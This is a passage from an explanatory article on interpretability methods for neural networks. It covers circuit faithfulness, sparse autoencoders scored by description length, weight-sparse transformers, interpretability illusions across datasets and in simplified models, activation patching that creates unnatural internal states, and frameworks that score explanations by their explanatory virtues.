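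A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Simplicity and faithfulness both favour this smaller circuit, and only completeness favours the larger one. Completeness matters less for explaining ordinary use, because the backup heads take over when someone has damaged the network, but an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about them.

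Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to it, partly because GPT-2 small gets only some of the prompts right, with 79.7% accuracy in that experiment. A circuit's average score does little to explain why the model fails on particular prompts.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

Neurons and attention heads may also be the wrong units to count. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks pack more concepts into their activations than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero. Its decoder then uses the active features to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of the original activations.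 A typical training objective is to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures fidelity. The second pushes features toward zero, much as the lasso does with coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of simplicity relative to fidelity. Researchers usually report simplicity as $L_0$, the number of active features per input.

This count has a loophole. A large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible input. Only one feature would be active at a time and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would just be a lookup table, like the table of all eight loan combinations.

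Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose scoring description length instead, meaning the number of bits needed to send the explanation to someone else. If each active feature's value takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ features, the length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because the sender has to specify both which features are active and how strongly. A larger dictionary therefore has a cost even if fewer features are active. The table applies this to GPT-2 small, with 7 bits for each value.

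| Encoding | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| One feature for every sequence of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest description either way, but with the corrected figure the lookup table has a shorter description than the raw activations. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which are negligible when a modest dictionary encodes a large dataset, but not when the dictionary has an entry for every possible sequence. The comparison favours the SAE in that the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two encodings are exact.

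Scoring by description length also changes which features look best. SAEs with large dictionaries tend to split one feature into many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. The loan population illustrates how the two scores treat this splitting. For yes/no features, the number of bits depends on how predictable each feature is.

| What the features record | Features | Average number active | Bits per applicant |
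|---|---|---|---|
| Job and default | "Job"; "no default" | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| Job and default | "Job, no default"; "job, default"; "no job, no default" | 0.83 | 2.49 |
| Job and income | "High earner"; "employed low earner" | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| Job and income | "Job"; if so, "high income" | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Describing job and default with three combined features leaves fewer features active but takes more bits. For job and income, the shortest description uses the fact that only employed people have high incomes, so it omits income for anyone without a job. In both cases, choosing the description with the fewest active features would mean choosing a longer one.

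A description that takes fewer bits doesn't necessarily explain the decisions better, though. The loan model approves people who have a job and no default, but that combination is one of the features that description length rejects. The score measures how many bits it takes to record the activations, and later layers may use combinations other than the ones that keep that number low.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but strokes are easy to recognise in digits, and the shortest description of a language model's activations may not be as readable.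 Finding the shortest description also requires training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute.

### Making the network simpler

A more drastic approach is to simplify the network instead of the explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe transformers trained at OpenAI with most of their weights (the adjustable numbers that connect components) set to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections to trace.

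The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target error, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. Gao and colleagues scored simplicity by the number of connections in the circuit.

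Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well overall. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the answer. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

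Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. The conflict between simplicity and capability therefore depends on how large a model someone can train. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

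They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training the sparse model together with layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

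Circuit size is still a proxy for how well people understand a circuit. Gao and colleagues worked out by hand how three circuits operate. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation from one task may not describe what the weight does in another.

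### When the data change

A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tried this on BERT, a language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and described events, and the sentences from novels that did so described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

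Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with randomly chosen neurons and four collections of text, totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random combinations of neurons did just as well as single ones, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

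One reason is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activations, and sentences that lie close together in a region tend to be similar. The sentences with the most extreme activations along any direction will therefore have something in common, even if the network doesn't use that direction to represent it. The explanation "This neuron detects questions about songs" could be right for Quora questions, but it omits that condition, so a reader might wrongly apply it to novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

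Simplified versions of a network can have the same problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, using data with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They simplified a network by taking the numbers that determine which tokens its second attention layer attends to and compressing them to a few dimensions, which they chose using 1,000 training examples.

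With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do. The compression seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the new arrangements required.

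Another simplification would instead have led a reader to expect too much of the original model. Friedman and colleagues restricted the attention layer to its single highest-scoring bracket, and the simplified model matched the original on everything except nesting deeper than in training, where it did slightly better.

They found similar gaps in larger models that had learned to predict Java code one character at a time. The largest gap came from simplifying an attention head that helps to repeat names from earlier in the code. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated names in Java but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. However, Java code with deeper nesting produced no noticeable gap. Testing on new data may fail to expose a bad simplification if the data don't require the details that it lost.

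Predicting a failure that nobody has observed yet is a harder test of an explanation. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then compares the average with a threshold. If this description is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should lower the average enough that the model closes it with only one. Both errors occurred in the full network. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

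Wang and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-2 small. Their circuit depends on detecting which name is repeated, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated the original name a third time gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. But they concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. Some heads also behaved in ways that their analysis of the original sentences didn't cover, so that analysis predicted the weakness without fully explaining it.

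### Internal states that never occur

Most of these tests change activations, which raises the question of realism inside the network. Activation patching replaces a component's activation during a run and measures how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the component probably matters, but the result depends on what replaces the activation.

Setting an activation to zero is simple but arbitrary. In the loan network, zeroing a unit that is 1 for people with a job marks an applicant as unemployed, but zeroing a unit that is 1 for people without a job marks them as employed. Wang and colleagues also found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. Random noise can likewise push activations to values that no input would produce.

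Replacing an activation with its average keeps that background signal, but the average may be unrealistic too. Two-thirds of the loan population have a job, so the job unit's average is 2/3, a value that no applicant produces.

Using an activation from another real input solves this for a single unit, but the resulting combination of activations may still be impossible. If the loan network also has a unit for income, copying that unit's activation from one applicant to another can insert a high income while the network is processing someone without a job.

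Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that this problem is almost unavoidable when patching single neurons. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius $r$. If we take the first neuron's value from the rightmost point and the second's from the topmost, the new state is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. The same happens for some pair of states in almost any other shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which every combination of values already occurs.

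They also measured the effect in practice for three common methods, including SAE reconstructions. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from one another.

More realistic replacements can make an explanation less complete. Gao and colleagues tested patching, which swaps activations between two similar prompts. In each pair, a variable starts as a set in one prompt and as text in the other, but its name is the same in both. Swapping activations therefore never changes the name, and the method misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Replacing activations with their averages over all the training data does remove the name. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfactory circuits.

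Gao and colleagues accept that replacing activations with averages can put the network in an unnatural state, but argue that this usually harms performance, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with a random one from real data. They say their circuits don't fully pass it.

Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim someone is testing. If the unnatural part of the change has no effect on later layers, it cannot affect a claim about the output. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an unnatural state can mislead. The network puts an input in class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero, and otherwise in class B. They added the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations of class B inputs, hoping to see what makes an input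 class A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second type | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both types | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B, first type | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Altered B, second type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes had the expected result. But the network assigned the first altered input to class A only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so this result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. An explanation can therefore pass its test even when the test puts the network in an unnatural state, although we can't tell from one constructed network how often this happens in real ones.

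Such a state can also cause problems later. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and another signal to represent context. In some contexts the altered input stayed in class A, but in others it switched to class C, which no natural input would have done at the same signal strength. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of context would miss the problem.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between an altered state and the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the method less accurate. In a simpler test with artificial data, the penalty by itself did better than the usual method on classes left out of training. Differences in how unnatural the altered states were accounted for 73% of the variance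 in accuracy, so realism and generality improved together in this case. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and the researchers have no general way to distinguish them.

Researchers also disagree about which results count as misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a direction in the activations, instead of a single neuron, can create an "interpretability illusion" by activating a normally dormant direction. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. It attributes the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

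### Scoring explanations by their virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two seemingly valid explanations of how the same model performs the same task, but the mechanisms they describe contradict each other. To help researchers choose between such explanations, the paper collects "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It gives a formula for most of them, but some are much easier to score than others. In the table, $E$ is the explanation.

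| Virtue | Definition | What scoring it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the observed data, given $E$ | Probabilities from the explanation |
| Fruitfulness | Probability of new data, given $E$ | The same, and a choice of new data |
| Co-explanation | How much better $E$ predicts the data together than one by one | Joint probabilities from the explanation |
| Simplicity | Number of entities, number of bits, or length of the shortest program | A choice among the three |
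| Hard to vary | No small edit improves log accuracy minus complexity | A measure of complexity and a list of edits |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws of neural networks | A judgement |

A circuit's accuracy is easy to score because one can run the circuit and read off its probabilities. A verbal explanation such as "This neuron detects questions about songs" is harder to score, because it gives no probabilities until somebody decides how strongly the neuron should respond to each sentence.

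The three kinds of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. For GPT-2 small, the lookup table is simpler than the SAE when measured by active features, but the SAE is simpler when measured in bits. The third measure, the length of the shortest program, is Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed and so is not a practical score.

Co-explanation has a stranger problem. Its formula is

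$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

where the $x_i$ are the observations. The full loan rule predicts every decision with certainty, so all these probabilities are 1 and its score is zero. Now take a vague explanation that "the model uses either job alone or income alone, with equal probability". It gives each approval of an employed low earner without a default a probability of 1/2. If we observe two such approvals, their joint probability is also 1/2, because the same feature decides both, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. The vague explanation therefore scores one bit, using logarithms to base 2, and beats the correct one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define co-explanation as one part of the log of accuracy, and the correct rule does win on the total. A designer should not maximise this part on its own.

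Whether an explanation is hard to vary depends on which edits count as small. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit becomes smaller and gets closer to the model's average performance if one removes the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. If removing them all counts as one small edit, the circuit is easy to improve, at least by a score that ignores completeness. If removing each head is a separate edit, whether the circuit is easy to improve depends on how each removal alone affects the score.

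Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their framework to clustering, SAEs, circuit analysis and compact proofs. A compact proof uses what researchers know about a network's mechanism to prove a guarantee about its performance, and a better understanding should allow a shorter proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take many of the virtues into account. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, co-explanation, general laws and unification (the ability to connect separate observations). They recommend defining simplicity more clearly, although the field already counts heads and features.

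None of the formulas directly penalises evidence from unnatural internal states. Scoring fruitfulness could expose some of the resulting mistakes, and simplifications that work only on familiar data, but only if the new data are demanding enough. Friedman and colleagues' simplified code models would have looked equally fruitful on Java with deeper nesting. The gap appeared only when the researchers tested other programming languages.
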